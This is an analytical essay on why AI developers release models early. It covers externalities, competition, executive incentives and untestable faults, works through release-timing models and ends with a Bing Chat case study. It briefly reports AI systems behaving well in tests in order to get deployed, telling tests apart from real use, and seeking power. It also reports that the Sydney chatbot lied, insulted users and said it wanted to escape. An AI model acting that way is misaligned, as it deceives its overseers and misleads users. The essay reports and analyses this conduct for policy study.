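# Why AI developers release powerful systems early: externalities, corporate incentives or technical difficulty

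## Three explanations of early release and how to tell them apart

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves when their general-purpose AI models are ready for the public. A release may be a chatbot open to anyone, paid access for other businesses, or a file that people can download and run on their own machines. Several models released since 2023 had serious faults at launch, and people disagree about why their developers did not wait.

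There are three competing explanations for why developers release powerful AI systems early. The economic explanation is that outsiders bear much of the harm, so a company has little reason to take it into account. The second is that corporate incentives favor speed, because the company has rivals and perhaps also because of the pay and ambitions of whoever chooses the release date. The third is technical difficulty, since developers lack methods that reliably make a model behave as intended or show beforehand whether it will. Policymakers need to know which explanation applies, because fining a company won't teach it how to detect a fault, and better tests won't stop a company that already knows about the fault from releasing the model anyway.

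### When a release counts as early

Here, a release is early if waiting would have reduced expected harm to everyone by more than society would have lost from the delay. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its actual probability, which may be well above the developer's estimate. A release can therefore be early even if, by luck, it hurts no one. If three more months of work would have left the fault in place, a release that caused harm may not have been early.

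The loss from delaying a release includes whatever users would have gained in the meantime, which can exceed the developer's revenue. It doesn't include sales lost to a rival, because those customers still get a product and the profit only moves from one company to another.

### Why unsafe products normally cost their makers money

In most industries, companies profit from making their products safer, at least up to a point. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains why. If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they pay less for a risky product or refuse to buy it. A company that sells one anyway damages its reputation, may face lawsuits, and gives regulators a reason to tighten the rules. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, it has to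 plan for those losses. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, companies should spend the socially optimal amount on safety.

Askell and colleagues expect market pressure, regulation and liability law to work poorly for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network any more than passengers can inspect aviation software, and if they rely on accidents after release to learn whether a system is safe, people are harmed first. Developers cannot fully interpret their own models either, so they may be overconfident. Regulators know even less, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move. Courts act only after the harm, and they cannot collect more than the company and its insurers have, so a firm worth $20bn would lose no more in a $100bn disaster than in a $20bn one.

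Harm to third parties is a separate failure, since it remains even when buyer and seller are both well informed. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who have no part in a decision, and it doesn't affect what the decision-maker pays or earns. Faulty car brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. In AI, a biased tool for predicting reoffending hurts the accused more than the court that buys it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, gives the example of software that helps someone make sexual images of another person without that person's consent. The price of the software doesn't reflect the harm to the victim.

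Internalising such a cost means making the firm bear it, for instance through liability, a tax or a fine. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how far existing liability law reaches, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and developers, application builders and users share the responsibility. Whether legal risk leads firms to hold products back is an empirical question.

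A large enough disaster hurts the developer's own customers and staff, so the harm is not entirely external. Askell and colleagues treat firms as pure profit-seekers only to study a bad case, but they do not find the assumption plausible, since many employees care what their products do to people.

### Rivals

Competition gives a firm a reason to hurry even if it pays for every harm it causes. A first-mover advantage is the extra market share or standing that a firm gains by releasing before its rivals. It may come from customers who find switching inconvenient, or from securing scarce chips, data and researchers. Fear of losing this advantage leads to preemption, in which a firm releases sooner than it would like because a rival might otherwise release first. Askell and colleagues describe how this can spread when one company cuts its testing and moves up in the expected order of release,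 which pushes the others down and gives them a reason to cut their own testing.

Drug companies also compete to be first to market, but they do not sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the consequences of failure than AI developers do. Competition does more damage when outsiders bear the harm, so it is hard to separate the effects of competition from those of externalities.

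The advantage of going first is also uncertain. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, and they know more about the market and the rules. Competition may even increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full benefit of its safety work. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, so it has little bearing on the largest risks.

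Many in the field nonetheless expect competition to lead to harmful releases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes an anonymous respondent's forecast that market pressure will push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". This forecast needs actual cases to support it.

### The people who choose the date

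The people who set a company's launch date may want something different from what its owners want. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an agent decides on behalf of principals whose interests differ from the agent's and who cannot fully observe the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the corporation and its director as an example, and notes that tight control would undermine the point of delegating. As *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) summarises the theory, part of the problem is that the agent has information the principal lacks. Agents also take more risk than their principals would like when they do not bear the full consequences.

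At an AI company, the agents are the executives who approve a launch, and the principals may be shareholders or a nonprofit board with a public mission. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) says the company capped its shareholders' returns partly to avoid an incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

Cautious employees face a similar pull. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his salary, shares and new colleagues' outlook might distort his judgement. Personal incentives can also delay release. A manager who fears blame may hold back a model that would benefit both the owners and the public.

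### When nobody can tell whether a model is safe

Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what behaviour training will produce, and cannot give the numerical safety assurances that mature safety-critical industries often require. Tests before release also don't reliably predict how models will behave in real use. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use.

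The problem is still unsolved for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

The difficulty of making an AI system safe does not by itself explain why a developer would release an unsafe one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a comparison with aircraft: if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed up, we should expect people not to fly, rather than to keep dying in crashes. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost roughly $20bn directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith analyses why someone might still deploy a misaligned system. He focuses on an extreme fault, an AI system that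 plans ahead and seeks power in ways nobody intended, but his analysis of the decision also applies to milder faults.

He separates what decision-makers believe about the system from the costs and benefits they count. A developer with wrong beliefs about a system can release it without knowing that it is misaligned. The main worry is a system that is useful and behaves well in every test, then misbehaves under conditions the tests left out. A capable enough system might behave well in tests because that gets it deployed. Blatant faults are less of a worry, because nobody would buy a cleaning robot that kills cats.

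A developer may also release a system knowing the risk. It may profit for a while before the trouble starts, or expect the trouble to be rare and easy to contain. It may want to keep up with a competitor, or to stop someone else from deploying first. Each release may add little to the total risk, but the risks from many developers add up, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is reckless or wrong. Carlsmith imagines a breed of chimpanzees smarter than humans that will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Some people would use them despite the danger, and candidates who didn't would lose elections to those who did.

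In his framework, ignorance fully explains an early release only when the developer does not realise how little it knows. A developer that knows its tests are poor can still wait, so if it releases the system anyway, some cost or benefit must have led it to do so.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm gains $0.5bn by releasing a model now instead of in three months. Waiting would cost society $0.5bn in total, but it would remove a 1% chance of a $100bn loss, which is $1bn in expected harm. Releasing now is therefore early, because the expected harm avoided by waiting is greater than the cost of the delay.

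The firm instead compares its own gain, g, with the loss it expects to bear, which is its share of the loss, s, times its estimate of the probability, q, times the size of the loss, L. It releases now if g > s × q × L.

| Situation | Gain from releasing now | Expected loss the firm counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss, no rival, correct estimate | $0.5bn | $1bn | Waits |
| Bears a tenth of the loss | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | Releases |
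| Bears the whole loss, but a rival raises the gain from speed | $2bn | $1bn | Releases |
| Bears the whole loss, but puts the chance at 0.1% | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | Releases |

The rival's presence adds $1.5bn to the firm's gain because that much business would otherwise go to the rival. Society loses nothing if the rival gets that business instead, so the release is still early, even though it now makes sense for a firm that would pay for all the damage.

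A conflict of interest inside the firm can also cause early release, even when the firm would bear the whole loss, faces no rival and judges the risk correctly, so that its owners want to wait. Suppose an executive gets $5m for launching on time and would lose $100m in shares and future pay after a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, his expected loss is $1m, so he launches.

Each cause is enough on its own to make a firm release early, so removing only one or two may not prevent it. For example, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss, has a rival and puts the chance of the loss at 0.1% weighs an expected loss of $10m against a gain of $2bn. Full liability raises the expected loss to $100m. Correcting the firm's estimate of the risk as well raises it to $1bn, which is still only half the gain. The firm waits in only one of the eight combinations of share, rivalry and belief, when it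 bears the whole loss, has no rival and is right about the risk. Damages of more than twice the harm would also stop a well-informed firm with a rival from releasing early, provided that it could pay them.

The result depends on these numbers and on a choice between two dates. When firms choose how fast to go, the causes may multiply each other's effect instead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds in a calibrated model of research speed that neither the contest between labs nor the externality explains the pace alone. The contest accounts for about 91% of the extra risk if the modeller removes it first and about 39% if the modeller removes the externality first, so in such a setting there is no single correct figure for how much of the haste is due to competition.

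### What evidence would separate the causes

The same arithmetic indicates what to look for in a real case.

| Evidence | Externality | Competition | Conflict inside the firm | Technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the harm? | Mostly outsiders | Anyone | Anyone, including the firm's owners | Anyone, including the firm itself |
| Did the developer know of the fault? | Yes, or it had no reason to look | Yes, or it cut testing short | Some staff did; the owners or board did not | No, despite serious testing |
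| What fixed the date? | The firm's ordinary plans | A rival's launch, real or expected | Bonuses, targets or personal standing | The end of tests that the model passed |
| Who lost the argument? | Anyone who spoke for outsiders | Staff who wanted time that management thought it could not afford | The owners or board, or staff whose warning never reached them | Nobody, because the testers agreed |

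Who bore the harm is probably the weakest of these clues. Harm to outsiders proves that an externality existed, but not that it caused the early release, since the firm might have released on the same day to beat a rival. A written warning from before the launch is more useful because it shows that the firm knew about the fault. The firm may still not have known how large the fault was, since a team can know that a model gives bad advice without knowing how many people will follow it.

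If a developer brings a launch forward after learning of a rival's plans, that is good evidence of preemption. But a developer may also cite rivals as an excuse, so it helps to ask what it would do if they slowed down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, from March 2026, Carlsmith gives an example of two countries that could each build superintelligent AI. For each country, the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds the AI first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. It can then be best for each to go slowly as long as the other does. He adds that some actors will rush whatever others do, because they don't think the risk is real or they want different things. Competition does not explain why a firm like that rushes.

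The sign of a principal-agent problem is a decision that management made against the wishes of the owners or the board, or without informing them. Overruled safety staff are not enough evidence on their own, because management may have done what the owners wanted. Models that a developer held back are also informative, especially if a rival was close behind. Outsiders often lack the documents to settle these questions. Bengio and colleagues note that much of what developers know about safety problems and internal test results is undisclosed.

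### The case for releasing sooner

Perhaps these releases are not early. OpenAI argued in 2023 that society should meet powerful AI in small steps, while the stakes are fairly low. This gives people and governments time to understand the systems and write rules, brings users the benefits sooner, and lets developers learn from real use, which matters because most expert predictions in the field have been wrong. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, connects this argument to a view of progress as continuous. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, studying today's model is the best way to learn how to make the next one safe. The company now attributes its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, to the older belief that progress would come in one sudden leap.

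Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Askell and Hadfield and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes that history. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his view that OpenAI already released GPT-2 in stages and that its caution suited what people knew then. On his account, gradual release is compatible with caution, and the disagreement is about how large the steps should be.

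Counting what developers learn from public use can change whether a release is early. Suppose three months of public use would reveal faults that would otherwise do $0.6bn of harm in later models. The delay then costs society $1.1bn instead of $0.5bn, which is more than the $1bn it saves, so the release in the example is no longer early. Technical difficulty strengthens this argument, because if laboratory tests miss the important failures, three more months of testing may find little. However, developers can also learn from use without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model exposed failures the company's tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

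The main reply is that some harms are irreversible. Trial and error made bridges and planes safe because each collapse or crash does limited damage. Carlsmith compares a misaligned, power-seeking system to an engineered virus, which gets harder to stop as it spreads, leaving far less room for error. Askell and colleagues object on similar grounds to waiting for failures to appear, and expect irreversible ones to become more likely as people rely on AI in more areas. Smaller harms can also be permanent, such as the spread of an intimate image online.

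The strength of the reply depends on how fast AI advances. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes a school of thought on which AI is "normal technology" and people will have a chance to adapt to it, as they did to the printing press. If that view is wrong, lessons from one model may come too late for the next. OpenAI accepts that there is a limit. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift and that it would then change its plans. In 2025 it wrote that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users. The 2025 document leaves the criteria for deployment to the Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs, which OpenAI writes and revises itself.

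## A model of two firms choosing when to release

A firm choosing when to release its model has to weigh the improvement from each extra week of work against the chance that a rival will release first. Economists study such choices with preemption games, mathematical models in which each player picks a date and the first to act gets a reward.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards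 that rival.

Suppose skill varies at random between 0 and 1, and nobody knows how skilled anyone is. Two teams that regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The risk is 80% with five such teams, and zero with two teams that mind losing half as much. If the two hostile teams learn their own skill, or everyone's, their risk rises from 50% to 67%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, later found that information about rivals has two opposing effects on risk, because states may learn that they are far apart in the race.

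These teams choose how careful to be, but not when to release. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the choice of release date. Qi calls the preprint "preliminary and incomplete", and parts of it are flawed, but the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Setting up the model

Two firms each start developing a model at the same moment. A model's quality after time t is q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt), which starts at 0 and approaches 1 at a pace set by γ. With γ = 1, the remaining gap to perfect quality shrinks by about 63% in each unit of time.

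Buyers value a model of quality q at q. The harm it does to society is (1 − q)², which is 0.25 at a quality of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a quality of 0.9. The firms pay for none of this harm.

The first firm to release takes a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. If they release at the same time, each gets half. Both discount future payoffs at a rate r. With r = 0.1, a payoff loses roughly a tenth of its value for each unit of time it takes to arrive.

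A firm with no rival picks the date that maximises e^(−rt) × q(t). It should keep working as long as the percentage growth rate of quality exceeds the discount rate, r. The two rates are equal at t = (1/γ) × ln((γ + r)/r), which here is ln 11, or 2.40. Quality is then 0.91, and the release has a present value of 0.715.

To find the best release date for society, Qi imagines a planner who controls both firms and counts the harm. For each firm, the planner maximises e^(−rt) × (q/2 − λ(1 − q)²). The value q is halved because each firm serves half the market, and λ is the weight on harm, set here to 1. If x is the remaining shortfall in quality, 1 − q, the best date satisfies 2.1x² + 0.55x − 0.05 = 0. The solution is x = 1/14, so the planner releases at time 2.64, with quality 0.93.

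So a single firm that ignores every bit of harm still waits about nine tenths as long as the planner would.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose there are two firms and the first to release gets 60% of the market. Once one firm has released, the other can't gain market share by hurrying, so it releases at 2.40. Releasing second is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286.

Leading at time t is worth 0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)). At t = 0.5 this is 0.225, and a firm would rather follow than release such a poor model. At t = 1 it is 0.343, and both firms want to lead. But if each expects the other to release at t = 1, each gains by releasing slightly sooner. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date until t = 0.72, when leading is worth no more than following and quality is only 0.51.

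| Who decides | α | First release | Quality | Harm | Net value to society if both firms release then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.705 |
| Single firm | – | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.702 |
| Two rivals | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.034 |
| Two rivals | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 | −0.587 |
| Two rivals | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | −1.131 |

Firms release earlier when the first-mover advantage is stronger. At α = 0.7, the AI models do society more harm than good.

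### Splitting the loss between the two causes

Qi splits society's loss into two parts. The externality accounts for the value lost when release moves from the planner's date to the date a single firm would choose, since a single firm has no rival and its only error is ignoring the harm. Preemption accounts for the further loss when release moves from the single firm's date to the date rival firms would choose.

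With α = 0.7, the total loss is 0.705 + 0.587 = 1.292. The externality causes 0.003 of it and preemption causes 1.289, or 99.8%. With a larger harm (λ = 10 instead of 1), the total loss is about 9.3, and the externality still accounts for only about 1% of it.

However, the split depends on which cause is removed first. Qi also considers a tax equal to the harm each release does, which removes the externality but leaves the rivalry. The first release then moves from 0.38 to 0.78 and the value to society rises from −0.587 to 0.109, which closes 54% of the gap. So the externality accounts for either 0.2% or 54% of the loss. Gan's model of research speed has the same problem, because each cause makes the other worse. A firm releases a much more harmful product when it is in a race, so making it pay for the harm matters far more then.

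Even with the tax, the firms release far too soon.

### When safety work doesn't sell

Preemption dominates in this model because Qi assumes that the same work makes a product sell and makes it safe. A firm that improves its product for customers therefore also protects everyone else. By the time a single firm is ready to release, it ignores hardly any harm to others.

Customers want a model that makes fewer factual errors, and so does anyone affected by their decisions. But some safety work protects other people without benefiting the customer. A customer who wants to make sexual images of a real person gains nothing from a filter that prevents it, and the filter may make the product worth less to him.

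Suppose instead that the product is already as good as buyers want, so its value is fixed at 1 and further work only reduces the harm. With the same harm function and discount rate, the planner would wait until 1.87. A single firm would release at once, because waiting costs it money and brings in nothing. Two rivals would do the same, so competition no longer makes a difference and the externality explains the whole gap.

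Real products are somewhere in between, so the model cannot show how much of early release is due to rivalry in general. It can still be applied to individual faults by asking whether customers would have paid for a fix. If so, a firm without rivals should have fixed the fault before launch. Otherwise, the firm had little reason to fix it, with or without a rival.

Qi's accounting also omits any benefit to users beyond what they pay, because the planner values each model at exactly what the firms earn from it. If users do gain more than they pay, society loses more from delay, and the best date may be earlier than 2.64.

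### Harm that nobody can predict

Qi also assumes that harm falls steadily and predictably as development goes on, that everyone always knows how dangerous the system is, and that enough work will make it safe. These assumptions rule out technical difficulty, so the model can't be evidence that technical difficulty matters less than the other two causes.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) drops this assumption. Its model has two periods, and at first nobody knows whether a product is safe. A firm that releases in the first period learns for certain whether its product is safe, and can withdraw an unsafe product before the second. A firm that waits can run tests, which never flag a safe product as unsafe but catch an unsafe one only some of the time.

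Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being unsafe. It earns the firm 1 per period if it is safe and costs it 12 in liability if it is not. Releasing at once loses 0.3 on average in the first period. By the second period, the firm either has a proven product or has withdrawn an unsafe one, which is worth 0.9 on average and brings the expected total to 0.6. If the firm's tests would catch 90% of unsafe products, waiting until the second period is worth 0.78 on average, so the firm waits. If they would catch only 50%, waiting is worth 0.3, so it releases at once.

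Poor tests can therefore lead a firm to release earlier even when it has no rival. In this example, if tests catch fewer than half of unsafe products, waiting to test is never the best choice, so the firm either releases immediately or never does.

Such a release is not necessarily early, since waiting for poor tests might not protect anyone. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm picks the socially best date if it is liable for the right share of the harm. That share is less than the full harm because the firm doesn't collect the full benefit. If users gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the harm.

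All this depends on the firm being able to withdraw the product before it does more damage. A company can switch off access to a chatbot, but it cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded.

In this model, a rival can lead a firm to release either earlier or later. The firms may race, especially if the first-mover advantage is large and their products are so similar that probably both are safe or both are unsafe. But when tests are poor, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what happens. Fewer firms then release in the first period than would maximize their joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the market moves from racing to this kind of waiting, and finally to neither firm wanting to release first. In Qi's model, firms can't learn from a rival's launch, so they don't have this reason to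 wait.

### Do both firms release together?

Qi states that both firms release at the preemption date, which is 0.72 when α = 0.6. The payoffs don't support this. A firm that ties at 0.72 gets half the market and earns 0.238. A firm that lets its rival release first and follows at 2.40 earns 0.286, or 20% more. With α = 0.8, the follower earns 60% more than a firm that ties.

Qi even proves, before stating the result, that a tie this early is not stable, because either firm would gain by releasing an instant sooner. The date of 0.72 also comes from assuming that the other firm waits until 2.40. The appendix briefly mentions random choices "to handle the simultaneous case", but this doesn't solve the problem.

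The older theory that Qi builds on suggests that the two firms will release at different times. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) summarises the theory as saying that competition brings the first release forward until releasing first and releasing second have the same payoff. One firm should therefore release a half-finished model at time 0.72, and the other a good one at time 2.40.

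This makes rivalry less harmful than Qi calculates, because only one of the two products is rushed. With α = 0.7, society's loss falls from 1.29 to about 0.65, and preemption still causes nearly all of that loss.

### Mandatory waiting periods

Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period makes AI models worse. A regulator would require each firm to submit its finished model and then wait before releasing it. The firm couldn't change the model while it waited, just as a drug company can't reformulate a drug while the US Food and Drug Administration reviews it. The first firm to submit would also be the first to release, so firms would race to submit.

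According to Qi, the firms respond to the wait by submitting earlier by exactly its length. With α = 0.7 and no wait, they release at 0.38. With a wait of 0.19, they submit at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but quality falls from 0.32 to 0.17 and the value to society falls from −0.587 to −1.144.

In Qi's equations, however, the wait delays the leader's and the follower's income by the same amount, so it reduces both payoffs by the same percentage. It therefore can't change which payoff is larger, and the firms submit at 0.38, when they would have released without the wait. Qi's appendix derives this condition but still gives the earlier date.

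In the corrected result, the waiting period delays the model's release to 0.57 but doesn't affect its quality. Because the model does more harm than good here, the delay raises the value slightly, from −0.587 to −0.576. If the model did more good than harm, the delay would lower the value slightly.

Earlier submission makes sense only if firms can keep improving the model while they wait. If they can, they file early, keep working, and release at 0.38 with the quality they would have had anyway, so a short waiting period has no effect. A wait longer than 0.38 does help, because nobody can release before it ends. Qi concludes almost the opposite, that any delay improves quality if development continues, but this is true only if firms can't file until their model is finished.

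None of these versions includes the usual reason for a waiting period, which is to let someone other than the developer look for faults. Qi concedes that a delay might be worthwhile if it helps regulators tell good models from bad ones. Qi identifies only one working system of this kind, in China, where generative AI services have needed a security assessment before launch since August 2023. Qi says it is an open question whether this has lowered the quality of Chinese models.

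Qi prefers a minimum quality standard. If no firm may release a model of quality below 0.93, none can release before time 2.64, and firms gain nothing by waiting longer. In the model, this standard solves the problem completely. But it requires a regulator who can measure quality, which is easy when everyone knows the harm function and may be impossible when tests miss the important faults.

### More firms

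Qi finds that more competitors make the first release earlier. With α = 0.6, it comes at 0.72 with two firms, 0.28 with three and 0.18 with four. This is because the leader keeps 60% of the market however many rivals it has, while the followers divide the remaining 40%, so each new firm makes following less attractive. If new firms also took customers from the leader, so that the leader always had one and a half times a follower's share, the first release would stay at 0.72 with any number of firms.

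*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), uses a different model from Qi's and also links more firms to more haste. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, AGI arrives sooner, and it is more likely to end in catastrophe.

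The Chicago model also has a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from building AGI. When there are more firms than that, each expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

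Unlike in Qi's model, where firms suffer none of the harm, firms here are among the victims, yet they still release early. Tan argues that the prospect of being harmed may not slow them down at all. If a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, it lowers the payoffs from leading and following by the same amount, so its size doesn't affect the release date. But this holds only if the chance of disaster is the same whichever choice a firm makes, because a firm that can lower that chance by waiting has a reason to wait.

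The two models also lead to different policies. In Qi's model, fewer firms are always better. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but can also lower the risk in a market with few firms, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in such a market. A firm that credibly promises to go slowly can also help, because its competitors should then slow down too.

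### Racing without harm to outsiders

One objection to all these models is that competition itself isn't the problem. Car makers, for example, compete on safety because their customers want it. On this view, races are a problem only when the harm falls on people other than the firms and their customers.

Allan Dafoe, who has worked on formal models of technology races, disagrees. He accepts that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse, but he argues that a firm also ignores the harm to its rival. Whatever it does to raise its own chance of winning lowers the rival's chance, so both firms put more into winning than is good for them jointly. He compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Nobody outside the auction is harmed, and each bidder pays only what he chose to bid, but together they waste money on a prize that one of them would have won anyway.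 In the same way, a firm can rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up.

Competition can make firms release too soon for both themselves and their buyers, even if no outsider is hurt. In Qi's model, the firms' payoffs don't include harm to the public. If both firms could commit to release at 2.40, each would earn 0.358. With α = 0.7, racing leaves each with 0.215, which is 40% less, and buyers get a worse product.

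Dafoe measures competitive pressure by how much a little more effort raises a firm's chance of winning. The pressure is low when one firm is far ahead or when luck mostly decides the winner, and high when the firms are level. This suggests that the gap between rivals matters as well as their number. In Qi's main model, however, the two firms are always exactly level.

### Actual release dates

Qi lists seven predictions about real releases and leaves a systematic test to later research. The first is that releases should cluster. Qi calls the release of four frontier models "within six days" in November 2025 the most striking confirmation. By Qi's own dates, xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and OpenAI rolled out GPT-5.1 between November 12 and 24.

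That is closer to two weeks than six days. More importantly, the corrected model predicts that one firm will release early and the other well after it, so if releases do cluster, that is evidence against the model.

Firms might release at about the same time for reasons other than fear of being second. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of launches around the Lunar New Year of 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu's GLM-5. The companies timed them for the weeks when people in China spend the most time online, much as film studios release films at Christmas.

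Qi's evidence that gaps between releases shrink as competition grows is also weak. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and four months to get from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But these are three releases by one company, which also had far more money and staff by the time it released GPT-4.

The best data come from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which tracks weekly sales of AI models from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses.

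So the first-mover advantage on OpenRouter is short-lived, whereas the leader in Qi's model keeps its share permanently. That should weaken the incentive to release first. But an AI model that earns most of its revenue in a few months loses a lot of it with each week of delay, which is a reason to hurry even when no rival is about to launch. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, and large companies that have built a model into their systems probably change more slowly.

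Zhang and colleagues also built a release game, using customer behaviour estimated from these data. Two developers decide each month whether to pay for a new release. In every case where the game settles into a stable pattern, they take turns releasing. The gap between one developer's release and the other's is one or two months if a release is cheap, and five or six months if it is expensive.

The real gaps look shorter. Anthropic, which had the largest revenue on the marketplace in most weeks, released eight of the 30 frontier models in the main sample, and the median one came a week after a rival's. If rivals had released the other 22 at random times over the period, the median gap would have been between three and four weeks. The releases may be somewhat bunched, but eight are too few to be sure. A one-week gap is also equally consistent with a quick response, a shared calendar or a race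 to be first.

The game includes no harm from releases. Without harm, a planner would release more often than the competing firms do, because customers gain more from new models than the firms can collect. Two firms that coordinated to maximise their joint profit would release even less often than competing firms, so competition brings the pace closer to the planner's. Whether rivals release too soon for society therefore depends on harm that doesn't show up in sales figures.

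*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a calibrated release game with a real decision, Anthropic's handling of its Mythos Preview model. The choice is whether to give defenders a model before attackers can use it, so the comparison provides little evidence about races between developers.

Even a complete list of launch dates would not show how often preemption happens, because it would not include what each firm had planned before it started worrying about a rival. Evidence of those plans is usually in internal documents or statements by the people who made the decision.

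## Bing Chat, February 2023: a launch timed against Google

Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its Bing search engine, left more of this evidence than most releases do. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, talked openly about Google at the time, and lawsuits later made some of the company's private messages public.

Microsoft was worried about Google well before ChatGPT. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far ahead Google was in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI that year and another $10bn in January 2023. GeekWire's account of the emails draws on more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

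OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it was on its way to 100 million users within two months. Google had been on "code red" since the release because ChatGPT threatened its dominance of search, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023).

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on Monday, February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft showed the new Bing. TechCentral reported that only "trusted testers" could use Bard, with a public version to follow "in the coming weeks". On the day of Microsoft's launch event, Bass (2023) wrote that the company hoped to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational search. Nadella told the *Wall Street Journal* that "a new race is starting". He also told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

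Google had 93% of the search market at the time. Gruber (2023) pointed out on his blog that Microsoft was letting real people use its chatbot and Google wasn't. Google had rushed to announce its chatbot but not yet to release it, perhaps because it had far more to lose from a bad one than Microsoft, whose search engine few people used.

Microsoft first opened the new Bing to a limited group. Within days, users were publishing conversations full of insults, lies and sulking from the chatbot. In the best-known one, with the journalist Kevin Roose, the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was "not happily married". Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty a day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*.

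### What Microsoft knew beforehand

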